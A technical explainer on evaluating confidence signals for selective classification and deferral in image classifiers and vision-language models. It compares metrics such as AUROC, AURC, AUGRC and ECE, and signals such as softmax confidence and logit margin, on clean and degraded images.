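Error-detection AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. If there are R right and W wrong answers,

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / (R × W)

The example has 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. With signal A, two right answers rank above the first wrong one and all eight rank above the second, which gives 10/16, or 0.625. With signal B, five right answers rank above each wrong one, which also gives 10/16.

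AUROC is suited to testing whether a confidence signal ranks answers as well on blurred images as on clean ones, because a random ranking scores 0.5 at any accuracy. It measures neither the model's accuracy nor the level of its confidence values. It also averages over the whole ranking, so two signals with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many errors fall among the few confident answers that a strict rule would accept.

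### Areas under the curve

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the selective risk over all coverages:

AURC = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n) / n

Franc and colleagues point out that this measure estimates the expected selective risk when someone picks the target coverage at random. The average is useful for comparing signals before choosing a target, although nobody picks the coverage at random when running a system.

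AURC is a poor way to compare clean images with degraded ones, because it rises as accuracy falls even if the ranking is perfect. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, worked out the lowest possible value for a model with error rate e:

AURC of a perfect ranking ≈ e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e)

Even with a perfect confidence ranking, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) rises with the classifier's error rate, from 0.001 at 5% to 0.094 at 40%. The excess AURC, or E-AURC, therefore subtracts this perfect-ranking value from the measured AURC. The paper that introduced E-AURC gives the example of a classifier for small photographs in 100 classes, which made about 29% errors on all images and 6% on the more confident half. A perfect ranking would have given an AURC of 0.048.

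E-AURC still depends on accuracy, even after subtracting the floor. A random order has an expected AURC equal to the error rate, so its E-AURC is 0.049 at 5% errors and 0.306 at 40%, which makes the same useless signal look six times worse on the harder images. Cattelan and Silva correct this by dividing E-AURC by the E-AURC of a random order, so that a perfect order always scores 0 and a random one 1. In the ten-answer example, signal A scores 0.72 and signal B 0.48.

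Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to AURC for a different reason, which also applies to the normalized version. A confident error counts again and again in the average, and it counts most where k is small. Among 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle. Traub and colleagues replace the selective risk with a generalized risk, which divides by all n answers instead of the k accepted ones:

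g_k = (wrong answers among the first k) / n

AUGRC is the average of g_k over all k, so an error in first place counts only twice as much as one in the middle. This is why signals A and B have the same AUGRC but different AURCs. In the paper that introduced AUGRC, using it changed the ranking of the confidence signals on five of the six benchmark data sets.

For a large set of answers, a short calculation links AUGRC to AUROC. If a threshold falls at a random place in the ranking, it accepts a given wrong answer with a probability equal to the share of answers ranked below it. A random right answer ranks below a random wrong one with probability 1 − AUROC, and a random wrong answer ranks below another wrong one with probability 1/2. With accuracy a and error rate e,

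AUGRC = e × [a × (1 − AUROC) + e/2]

If only the confidence signal changes and the answers stay the same, a and e are fixed, so AUGRC and AUROC always rank signals in the same order. AUGRC adds information when the answers change too, as when a builder compares two models. It also works when some mistakes are worse than others. This matters because plain accuracy is often a poor measure when some classes are much rarer than others, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes.

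Whether AURC's extra weight on confident errors is a flaw depends on the use. Traub and colleagues want to measure the whole system, including the cases it might reject, and the extra weight is hard to justify for that purpose. But if a factory accepts only the most confident tenth of its model's answers, errors among those answers do the most harm, and AUGRC gives them less weight than AURC does. For that factory, coverage at the required risk is a better measure than the area under a curve.

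### How far the signal falls short of a perfect ranking

As the first section described, a perfect ranking makes no errors up to a coverage equal to the accuracy a. At a higher coverage c, its selective risk is 1 − a/c. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance from this ideal, in accuracy, the selective classification gap, and the area of the gap over all coverages is E-AURC. They list five causes for it:

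- **Noise in the images.** Even the best possible classifier cannot be sure of the label.
- **Limits of the model.** A better model could have got the answer right.
- **Ranking error.** The signal accepts answers with a lower chance of being right and rejects others with a higher chance.
- **Small samples.** The measured gap differs from the true one by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of test images.
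- **Residual slack.** This covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

The list of possible causes is useful, but the mathematics behind it is weaker than the presentation suggests. The theorem bounds the gap by the sum of the first three terms, plus the sampling term when the gap is measured on a finite test. This bound is false as printed. The term for the model's limits is the difference between the chance that the model's answer is right and the chance that the label is 1, so it is zero whenever the model answers 1. Suppose a model answers 1 for every image, and label 1 is correct with probability 0.1 each time. At 5% coverage, a perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy and the model gets 10%, so the gap is 90 points. The three terms add up to only 10 points, all of it noise.

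The bound holds if the second term is instead the difference between the best achievable chance of being right and the model's own chance. That difference is 80 points here. Even then, the bound does not split the gap into parts, because at full coverage the gap is zero for every signal, while the terms add up to the model's whole error rate.

The shift term has even less support, because Rabanser and Papernot add it after the theorem and their proof does not cover it. They say that shift widens the gap by no more than a certain distance between the training data and the test data. This distance is the largest difference between the two datasets in the average value of any function from a chosen family. The bound is the same at every coverage and for every confidence signal, so a builder can't use it to tell which signal blur will hurt least. In their experiments, they measured a gap that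 grows with severity, but that growth does not follow from the bound.

The first line of their detailed proof contains an exact split that needs no shift term if the builder applies it to the degraded images directly:

gap = (perfect ranking − best possible signal) + (best possible signal − actual signal)

The best possible signal ranks images by their true chance of a right answer. For example, suppose a model is always right on 400 of 1,000 blurred images, right half the time on another 400, and always wrong on the last 200. Its accuracy is 60%. At 60% coverage, a perfect ranking would accept only the right answers and make no errors. The best possible signal would accept the 400 images the model always gets right and 200 of those it gets right half the time, so 500 of the 600 answers would be right, or 83%. If the actual signal gets 75%, a better signal could recover only 8 of the 25 missing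 points, and no signal could recover the other 17. In practice nobody knows the true chances, so this split is more useful for explaining the gap than for measuring it.

### Calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence values with the frequency of right answers. The usual method sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

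In the first section's example, 300 answers had a confidence of 0.95 and 700 had 0.45, with 60% right in both groups. Mean confidence was 0.60, the same as accuracy, so comparing the two did not show the miscalibration. ECE does show it, because it averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, giving 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.21.

A low ECE puts a tight limit on unexpected errors among accepted answers only if coverage is high. When the threshold falls on the edge of a bin, the error rate among accepted answers can exceed the rate their confidence implies by up to ECE divided by coverage. With an ECE of 0.02, that is 2.5 percentage points at 80% coverage but 20 points at 10% coverage. A strict rule accepts few answers on badly degraded images, so the limit is loosest there.

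Builders often lower ECE with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T before the softmax. With a single confidence value c, such as a number the model states, the equivalent is to divide its log-odds by T:

ln(c′ / (1 − c′)) = ln(c / (1 − c)) / T

The right-hand side increases with c for any positive T, so the order of the answers does not change, and neither do AUROC, AURC, AUGRC or coverage at a fixed risk.

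Ferdous tried this with a temperature of 0.5, fitted on clean photographs of food. That temperature raises a confidence of 0.90 to 0.988 and one of 0.87 to 0.978. ECE on clean images fell from 0.090 to 0.002, since the model was right on about 99% of them. In the darkest condition the model was right on only 22%, so raising its confidence increased ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

With three or more labels, changing the softmax temperature T can change which of two images has the higher confidence, because the largest output depends on all the logits. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits (−2, −3, −3) for one image and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. The first image has the higher confidence at T = 1, 0.576 against 0.512, but the second has the higher confidence at T = 3, 0.428 against 0.411. A pair changes order whenever it ties at a temperature between 1 and the chosen one, so swaps can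 be common even though two images tie only at isolated temperatures. Rabanser and Papernot argue from those isolated ties that swaps are very rare. The effect can be large with the 1,000 labels of ImageNet. When Cattelan and Silva chose the temperature to minimize AURC, the normalized AURC of EfficientNet-V2-XL fell from 0.44 to 0.20, while that of VGG16 did not change.

### A nearly constant signal can look calibrated

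*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) measured two confidence signals from the same vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on clean and degraded photographs. The model's stated confidence had a better ECE than its internal confidence, 0.011 against 0.053. But the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, against 0.95 for the internal confidence.

The stated confidence was nearly always about 0.9, and the model was right about 90% of the time. If a signal has the same value c for every answer, its ECE is the distance between c and the accuracy. The ECE can therefore be close to zero even though the signal is useless for deferral, as the first section explained.

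The ECE of 0.011 also seems to hide differences between conditions. In this study the model was right on 60% of the darkest images, and in Ferdous's earlier study of the same model the average stated confidence never fell below 0.87. If that held here too, the ECE for the darkest condition was at least 0.27. That condition alone would add 0.014 to an average over the 19 conditions, which is already more than 0.011. The study therefore probably binned the answers from all conditions together, so that underconfidence on easy images cancelled out overconfidence on dark ones. ECE should be calculated separately for each condition.

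### One wrong answer among 100

In the earlier study, Qwen2-VL-2B was right on 99% of about 100 clean photographs, and its internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.97). This looks like solid evidence of a good signal.

An accuracy of 99% on 100 images means one wrong answer, so the AUROC depends only on where that answer ranks by confidence. An AUROC of 0.92 means that about 91 of the 99 right answers ranked above the wrong one and 8 did not. A useless signal would be equally likely to put the wrong answer in any of the 100 places, so it would do at least this well 9% of the time.

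The bootstrap interval does not include this uncertainty. The bootstrap draws 100 answers with replacement from the original 100 and recalculates the AUROC, in this case 2,000 times. About 37% of these samples don't contain the wrong answer, so their AUROC is undefined. In the rest, every wrong answer is a copy of the same photograph with the same confidence, so only the right answers vary. Treating the AUROC of 0.92 as a simple proportion of 99 answers gives an interval from 0.87 to 0.97, almost exactly the published one. The interval therefore describes how well the test located that one photograph among the right answers, but a builder needs to know where the next wrong answer would fall.

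Ferdous treats the difference between internal and stated confidence as statistically robust in four conditions, where the interval for internal confidence lies entirely above the one for stated confidence. Accuracy was 99% in at least three of the four, which leaves few errors to test either signal on. The comparisons with more errors are better evidence, even where the intervals overlap.

The smaller of the two groups, right or wrong answers, limits the precision of AUROC. With many right answers, W independent wrong ones and an AUROC of A, the standard error is at most about √(A(1 − A)/W). For an AUROC of 0.9, this bound is 0.06 with 25 wrong answers and 0.03 with 100. On clean images, a model with 99% accuracy has to answer about 10,000 questions to make 100 errors. On badly degraded images, the right answers may be the smaller group.

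### Two conditions in one pool

Suppose a model answers 100 clean images, always with a confidence of 0.95, and gets 99 right. It then answers 100 degraded images, always with a confidence of 0.80, and gets 40 right. All the confidence values within each condition are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 in both.

Now pool the answers. There are 139 right and 61 wrong ones, which makes 8,479 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 99 × 60 = 5,940 pairs, and 99 × 1 + 40 × 60 = 2,499 pairs are ties. The pooled AUROC is

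(5,940 + 2,499/2) / 8,479 = 0.85

The signal separates clean images from degraded ones, but within each condition it does not separate right answers from wrong ones. It is still somewhat useful, because a threshold of 0.9 would send all the degraded images to a person. But an image quality check could do the same, and the signal cannot pick out the 40 degraded images that the model answered correctly.

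The pooled AUROC also depends on the proportion of clean to degraded images. With 1,000 clean images instead of 100, and the same confidence values and accuracies, it rises to 0.91. Two papers that pool different shares of degraded images can therefore report different AUROCs for identical signals. A builder should calculate the AUROC within each condition and report the pooled value only as a supplement.

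A high AUROC within a condition does not guarantee that a fixed threshold is safe, because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the confidence values, not their level. In the first section's example, the signal ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, giving an AUROC of 1, but the level of its values had not changed and 29% of the accepted answers were wrong.

### Two strict tests, tried on brain scans

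Two further tests show how well a signal can do at best and whether the confidence values are needed at all. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) applied them to the stated confidence of eight open vision-language models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Each model judged whether single slices of brain MRI scans showed a tumour or gross abnormality. Of the 3,888 slices, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a kind of brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers. The study tests a change of population rather than image corruption, so it gives no direct evidence about blur or darkness.

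In the first test, the researchers tried every threshold and kept the best one after seeing the results. This favours the signal, since a builder has to choose the threshold beforehand. Passing the test therefore doesn't guarantee that the signal will work on new patients, but failing it is strong evidence against the signal. On the glioma patients, none of the eight models had a threshold that selected even a small set of slices with at most 5% errors. With up to 10% errors allowed, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the slices, and none of the other models could answer more than 2.5%.

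The second test compares the threshold with a rule that ignores confidence and accepts all "yes" answers, all "no" answers, or every answer, whichever covers the most slices within the error limit. The table shows the share of the patients' slices that each rule could cover with at most 20% errors.

| Model | Best confidence threshold | Best rule without confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.8% | 0% |
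| Gemma-4-12B | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 2.5% | 0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 35.2% |
| The other three | 0% | 0% |

At the 20% error limit, accepting every "yes" covers more slices than any confidence threshold for Gemma-4-12B and MedGemma-4B. Confidence has a large advantage for Qwen3.6-27B, but that advantage is fragile because accepting every "yes" missed the limit by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The clearest sign of useful confidence is Gemma-4-12B's result at the 10% limit. No rule that ignores confidence could have met that limit, because every model's "yes" answers were wrong at least 14% of the time and its "no" answers at least 54%.

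To explain these results, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues split the covariance between confidence c and correctness z, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q) × (μ₁ − μ₀) × (PPV − NPV) + q × Cov(c, z | yes) + (1 − q) × Cov(c, z | no)

Here q is the share of "yes" answers, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the model's mean confidence in its "yes" and "no" answers. PPV is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and NPV is the share of "no" answers that are right. The first term is positive when the model is more confident in the kind of answer that is more often right. Only the last two terms reflect differences between right and wrong answers of the same kind.

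Gemma-4-12B's average confidence depended almost entirely on its answer. Its mean confidence was 0.969 when it correctly said "yes", 0.970 when it wrongly said "yes", and 0.905 when it said "no", whether right or wrong. Among the patients, "yes" was right 83% of the time and "no" about 44%, so higher confidence went with being right, and the first term is about +0.006. Among the healthy volunteers, every "yes" was wrong, so higher confidence went with being wrong. The first term there is about −0.016, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.82. This correlation changed sign between the two populations for all eight models, though for some it was close to zero among the patients.

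These values of the first term are approximate because the published mean confidences combine both populations. A covariance can also miss a small group of very confident, very reliable answers, so the search over thresholds is the more direct test.

The share of slices that contain a tumour also affects how often a "yes" is wrong. About 70% of the patients' slices were positive, and 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong. If only 10% of the slices were positive and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 81% of its "yes" answers would be wrong. Testing on the wrong population can also favour the worst model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would meet a 20% error limit on the volunteers without deferring anything, yet it found only 4% of the patients' lesions.

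The labels are the study's main weakness. They come from masks based on several kinds of scan, so an abnormality in the mask may not be visible on the slice the model received. The failure at 5% is the result most sensitive to these labeling errors. When the researchers kept only large lesions and slices well away from any lesion, four retested models still failed at 5%, but GLM-4.6V-Flash rose from 2.5% coverage to 56% at the 20% limit.

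Both tests use only the data in the test plan, so a builder can run them in every degraded condition. In the shop example, the rule without confidence would accept answers that name certain products, such as those with an unmistakable shape, and defer the rest. The builder should choose these products using the development images, because a search through many products after seeing the test results will find some that look reliable by luck. If this rule accepts answers for as many blurred photographs as the confidence threshold does at the same error rate, the threshold adds nothing in that condition.

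## Choosing a confidence signal for an image classifier

A trained classifier can supply several confidence signals, the most common of which is the largest softmax output. In a large 2023 study, Jaeger and colleagues found it often hard to beat, and Rabanser and Papernot use it as their baseline for that reason. Other signals use the same logits differently, combine several runs of a network, or compare the image with the training images. They differ in what the builder needs and in how much computing each image takes.

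| Signal | Needed besides the classifier | Computing per image |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | nothing | one run |
| Logit margin | nothing | one run |
| Normalized maximum logit | a few hundred labelled images | one run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | dropout layers in the network | many runs |
| Deep ensemble | several separately trained networks | one run of each |
| Distance in feature space | training images | one run and a comparison with stored features |
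| Likelihood ratio | labelled training images | one run and two such comparisons |

### Two signals from the same logits

Suppose a classifier with five labels gives one photograph the logits (4, 2, 2, 2, 2) and another the logits (4, 3, −1, −1, −1). The largest softmax outputs are

first photograph: e⁴ / (e⁴ + 4e²) = 54.6 / 84.2 = 0.65

second photograph: e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³ + 3e⁻¹) = 54.6 / 75.8 = 0.72

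The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest, so it is 4 − 2 = 2 for the first photograph and 4 − 3 = 1 for the second. Softmax confidence is higher for the second photograph, so a rule that can accept only one of the two would accept the first if it used the margin and the second if it used softmax confidence.

The highest softmax output reflects the total probability given to all the other labels, while the margin compares the top label only with the runner-up. If the softmax outputs were the true probabilities, ranking answers by the highest output would be right, by Chow's rule. But if the classifier gives too much probability to implausible labels, the margin may rank the answers better.

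Rescaling the logits, as temperature scaling does, can change the softmax order. Doubling every logit in the example gives softmax outputs of 0.93 and 0.88, so the first photograph now ranks higher. Liang and colleagues prove that as the scale grows, the softmax order approaches the order given by the margin, which is the same at every scale. They credit LeCun and colleagues with using the margin to reject handwritten digits in 1989, and found no other use of it for selective classification with neural networks before their own.

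However, the margin is not a probability, so a builder who knows the costs still cannot set its threshold to 1 − d and has to choose one using labelled images.

### Normalizing the largest logit

Cattelan and Silva adjust the logits of each image before taking the largest one. They subtract the mean m of the logits and divide by a measure of the logits' overall size:

s(x) = (z_max − m) / (|z₁ − m|^p + … + |z_K − m|^p)^(1/p)

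With p = 4, the first photograph scores 1.6 / 1.606 = 0.996 and the second scores 3.2 / 3.555 = 0.900, so this score ranks them in the same order as the margin does. A larger p gives more weight to the logits farthest from the mean and less to the many near it. The builder tries several values of p on labelled images not used in training and keeps the one with the lowest AURC. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, fewer than 500 images were enough to come close to the best result.

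This can help when a classifier's softmax confidence is poor. With softmax confidence, EfficientNet-V2-XL could not get below 5% errors at any coverage, but with this change it reached 2% errors at 55.3% coverage. Its normalized AURC, where 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 a random one, fell from 0.44 to 0.17. The margin, which needs no tuning, lowered it to 0.19. On VGG16, an older and less accurate network, softmax confidence was already the best choice, with a normalized AURC of 0.184, and the margin raised this to 0.205.

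Of the 84 ImageNet classifiers that Cattelan and Silva tested, 58 gained noticeably from a new signal. The average gain in normalized AURC was 0.069 for the normalized maximum logit and 0.055 for the margin, so the margin gave about 80% of the benefit without needing labelled data. Both averages count a classifier that gets worse as a gain of zero, which assumes that the builder compares the new signal with softmax confidence and keeps softmax if it does better.

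Cattelan and Silva found that the classifiers with poor ranking tended to be underconfident rather than overconfident. They suspected two common training methods but had not confirmed that these were the cause. Label smoothing trains the network to give some probability to wrong labels, and mixup trains it on blends of two images with blended labels. Both could leave too much probability on unlikely labels, which would give the margin an advantage.

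### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout switches off random units of a network during training so that the network does not come to rely on any one of them. Normally all units stay on after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching them off at random, runs the same image many times, and averages the softmax outputs for each label. The largest average is the confidence. If three runs give a label 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its average is 0.6. Thirty runs take about thirty times as much computing as one, unless dropout is applied only in the last layers and the output of the earlier layers can be reused.

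A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained separately from different random weights. Suppose one network has a confidence of 0.9 in its label for each of two images. Four other networks also give the label 0.9 on the first image, but on the second they give it 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The averages are 0.90 and 0.64, so the ensemble ranks the second image lower. Rescaling the first network's confidence could not do this, because that confidence is the same for both images.

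Rabanser and Papernot compared four methods on clean photographs in 100 classes: softmax confidence, temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and ensembles of five networks. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the distance from a perfect ranking almost unchanged. Ensembles reduced that distance the most.

Part of that improvement may come from more accurate predictions rather than better confidence ranking. An ensemble usually makes fewer errors than one of its members, and this comparison used E-AURC, a score that also depends on accuracy. Cattelan and Silva left ensembles out of their tests, citing evidence that ensembles may simply be better classifiers, with no special ability to estimate confidence. A builder with enough computing power benefits from fewer errors either way, but should compare the ensemble with a single larger network that takes as much computation to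 run.

### Distance from the training images

Before its final layer, a network turns the image into a list of numbers called features. To compute a distance signal, we store the features of the training images and assign low confidence to a new image whose features are far from them.

The nearest-neighbour version finds the training image that is, say, 50th closest to the new one, and uses the negative of its distance as the confidence. This can take a lot of memory. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs, at four bytes per feature, takes about 10 gigabytes.

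The Mahalanobis version stores only the mean features of each class and one table of how the features vary together. It then measures the distance to the nearest class mean in units of the normal spread. If one feature has a spread of 1 and another a spread of 10, and the two vary independently, a deviation of 5 counts as five spreads on the first feature and half a spread on the second. In symbols, with features v, class means μ_i and covariance matrix Σ,

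s(x) = −min over i of (v − μ_i)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_i)

Both versions are meant to detect unfamiliar images, which is a different task from detecting wrong answers. A strange photograph of a zebra may be far from every training image and still be easy to classify. A blurred leopard whose features resemble those of lions is close to many training images but is misclassified. Liang and colleagues tested signals made for detecting unfamiliar images and concluded that they do not work well for deferral.

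### Likelihood ratios

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, change the distance signal to address errors directly. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. Let p_c(x) be the density of images like x among those the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) the density among those it gets wrong. By the lemma, accepting an image only when p_c(x) / p_w(x) is above a threshold lets through the fewest wrong answers of any rule that rejects the same share of right answers.

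This ideal is the same as Chow's. If a share π of all answers is right and q(x) is the probability that the answer on x is right, then

q(x) / (1 − q(x)) = π / (1 − π) × p_c(x) / p_w(x)

For example, if 80% of answers are right, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1 before looking at the image. If images like x are half as common among the right answers as among the wrong ones, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and q(x) is 0.67. Since q(x) rises with the ratio, ranking the images by either gives the same order. The method of estimating the ratio is new.

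Heng and Soh run the classifier on the labelled training images and split them into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. One version of their method, Δ-KNN, measures a new image's distance u to its nearest neighbours in the correct group and its distance v to its nearest neighbours in the incorrect group. The confidence is ln v − ln u, with each logarithm averaged over the nearest 25 neighbours in the main tests. If u = 0.5 and v = 0.8, the confidence is ln 1.6, or about 0.47, and swapping the distances gives −0.47. The other version, Δ-MDS, does the same with Mahalanobis distances to class means. The versions that worked best also add the logit margin, with the two parts weighted so that neither greatly outweighs the other.

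Heng and Soh prove that both versions are optimal, but their assumptions limit what the proofs guarantee. The proof for Δ-KNN assumes that the number of training images grows without limit. The proof for Δ-MDS assumes that the features of correctly classified images follow one Gaussian distribution and those of misclassified images follow another, whereas the actual procedure uses separate means for 1,000 classes and takes the nearest in each set.

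Degraded images create a larger problem because the lemma applies to p_c and p_w on the images the system receives in use, but the procedure estimates them from the training images. If blur moves leopard images in among the lion images, their neighbours are sharp images of lions that the classifier got right, so the estimated ratio is high while the true one is low. Experiments therefore need to test whether the signal still works on degraded images.

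### Signals that a network learns

A builder can also train a second network to recognize the classifier's errors. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trains one to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The classifier's answer is right if that probability is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of labels, because some other label must then have a higher probability. Values in between are ambiguous. If the classifier calls a leopard a lion with probability 0.9, its softmax confidence is 0.9, but the probability it gave to the correct label is at most 0.1. The correct label is unknown in use, so the method's usefulness depends on how well the second network predicts this probability. Corbière reports that it detected errors better than strong baselines, both in image classification and in labelling the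 pixels of street scenes.

Other methods train the classifier and the deferral rule together, with mixed results. Liang and colleagues tested SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output for deciding when to answer. On small photographs in ten classes, that output did about as well as the logit margin. On ImageNet, it did worse than both the margin and the softmax confidence from the same network. Liang and colleagues and Cattelan and Silva both cite a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues, who found that several such methods gave better results when softmax confidence replaced the special output.

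### Tests on corrupted images

Early work on uncertainty under shift focused on calibration. Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that a shift can harm calibration, especially after a correction such as temperature scaling. Cattelan and Silva cite this result and ask whether tuning a signal on clean images causes similar harm to selective classification.

They tuned each signal on 5,000 clean ImageNet photographs and tested it on corrupted versions of the other 45,000. With ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, accuracy was 80.8% on clean images and 58.9% at severity 2, averaged over the corruption types. They measured the share of these corrupted images the system could answer while restoring accuracy to 80.8%. Softmax confidence allowed 52.3% coverage, softmax with a tuned temperature 55.9%, and the normalized maximum logit 58.6%. A perfect ranking would have allowed 72.9% (58.9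 divided by 80.8). The normalized maximum logit, although tuned on clean images, therefore closed about 30% of the gap between softmax confidence and a perfect ranking on corrupted ones.

The logit margin's advantage over softmax confidence can be much larger when the model answers only the images it is most confident about. Liang and colleagues tested EVA, a large and accurate vision transformer, on a mix of clean ImageNet photographs and photographs with 19 kinds of corruption at severity 3. Averaged over all coverages, the selective risk was 5.9% with softmax confidence and 4.8% with the logit margin. Averaged over coverages up to 10%, it was 4.5% with softmax and 0.24% with the margin, because softmax ranked too many errors among its most confident answers.

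The fault also appeared on clean images, where the average risk at coverages up to 10% was 3.2% with softmax confidence and 0.16% with the margin. Corruption therefore did not cause it, and a test on clean images would have exposed it. The margin's advantage is also specific to certain classifiers. Another model, tested on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, some in places that were not in the training data, had an average risk over the same coverages of 1.4% with softmax confidence and 1.8% with the margin.

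Heng and Soh tested more severe damage, mixing clean ImageNet photographs with ones corrupted at severity 5. The table gives the normalized AURC for ResNet-50, EVA and a version of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions of the labels.

| Signal | ResNet-50 | EVA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 0.203 | 0.215 | 0.328 |
| Largest logit, not normalized | 0.260 | 0.301 | 0.423 |
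| Logit margin | 0.193 | 0.163 | 0.226 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.23 | 0.236 | 0.426 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.900 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Δ-MDS | 0.338 | 0.164 | 0.224 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.529 | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Δ-MDS plus logit margin | 0.180 | 0.143 | 0.170 |
| Δ-KNN plus logit margin | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.175 |

Plain distances did worse than softmax confidence on all three classifiers. On ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance scored 1.23, which is worse than deferring at random. Separating the training images the classifier got right from those it got wrong helped a lot, but on ResNet-50 the ratio signals still did much worse than softmax confidence when used alone.

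Combining the ratio with the margin gave the best scores throughout. Adding the ratio improved on the margin alone by 0.056 on CLIP, 0.020 on EVA and 0.013 on ResNet-50. One possible reason for this order is that this version of CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels, so its errors on the ImageNet training images resemble its errors on new ones. A network trained on those images makes fewer errors on them, and those errors may be less typical. Heng and Soh did not test this explanation.

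The method was tested with different numbers of labelled images, using CLIP on clean photographs. With all the training images, Δ-KNN plus the margin had a normalized AURC of 0.187, against 0.246 for the margin alone (lower is better). Its score rose to 0.200 with 10% of the images and to 0.245 with about one image per class, where it was no longer a useful improvement on the margin. Δ-MDS plus the margin needs more data because it estimates a mean for every class, and it scored 0.638 with 1% of the images.

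### Does the ranking get worse, or only the accuracy?

All these signals give worse risk-coverage curves on corrupted images. Cattelan and Silva attribute this to the fall in accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot instead report that the curve falls farther below the curve for a perfect ranking as corruption becomes more severe, and conclude that "abstention no longer isolates easy inputs".

Cattelan and Silva measured normalized AURC for all 84 classifiers on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet, and for six of them on ImageNet-C. Normalized AURC got worse on both. But less accurate classifiers already had worse normalized AURC on clean images, and the results on shifted images followed the same trend, so a good classifier on corrupted images behaved much like a weaker one on clean images.

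Rabanser and Papernot measured the selective classification gap at three severities. They also found a gap under a natural shift, on Camelyon17, where a classifier looks for cancer in tissue images from a hospital system not in its training data.

A wider gap between the signal and a perfect ranking does not prove that the signal has become worse at separating right from wrong answers, even though the perfect ranking already takes the lower accuracy into account. Suppose a signal has only two values and is "high" for 92% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, on both clean and degraded images. It separates right from wrong answers equally well in both conditions, yet most of the measures change (with ties broken at random).

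| Measure | Clean, 95% accuracy | Degraded, 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy at 63% coverage | 98.9% | 87.3% |
| The same with a perfect ranking | 100% | 94.9% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| E-AURC | 0.012 | 0.091 |
| Normalized AURC | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The gap grows sevenfold because there are many more wrong answers to exclude, and a fifth of them still get through. The widening that Rabanser and Papernot observed could therefore occur even if the signal separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Their curves also cannot support the further claim that classifiers become "over-confidently wrong", because the curves depend only on the order of the answers, not on the level of confidence.

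Normalized AURC is much less sensitive to accuracy, but it also rises in the example, so part of the trend that Cattelan and Silva found may come from the measure itself. A trend across classifiers also does not show that accuracy is the cause. Blur could remove details that a classifier needs both to label images correctly and to assign lower confidence to its errors, and then accuracy and ranking would fall together.

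The two findings are compatible. One is that the shortfall grows with severity, and the other is that it is about as large as we would expect from the lower accuracy. To tell whether the signal itself gets worse, we need its AUROC at each severity, with the same classifier and signal throughout.

Heng and Soh found that, with softmax confidence, the normalized AURC of ResNet-50 fell from 0.248 on clean images to 0.203 on a mixture of clean images and corrupted ones at severity 5. It also fell for EVA and CLIP. The lower scores are probably due to pooling rather than better ranking on corrupted images, because pooling can make a signal look better than it is within either condition, as the previous section explained.

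If the AUROC is as high on blurred images as on clean ones, the signal still separates correct predictions from errors equally well, and the most promising remedy is a classifier that makes fewer errors on blurred images. If the AUROC falls, another signal may recover part of the drop.

### What to pick

The choice of classifier usually matters more than the choice of signal. On Heng and Soh's mixture of clean and severely corrupted photographs, EVA with plain softmax confidence had an AURC of 0.064. Even with their best signals, CLIP had 0.111 and ResNet-50 had 0.219. A builder should therefore compare classifiers by their accuracy on degraded images before refining the confidence signal.

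The builder can record the classifier's logits once and compute softmax confidence, the logit margin and the normalized maximum logit from them. The builder should then compare these signals by their coverage at the required error rate, separately for each condition in the development set. If the margin does as well as the normalized logit, the margin is the better choice because it has nothing to tune. If softmax confidence does as well as either, as it did for VGG16, there is no reason to switch to another signal.

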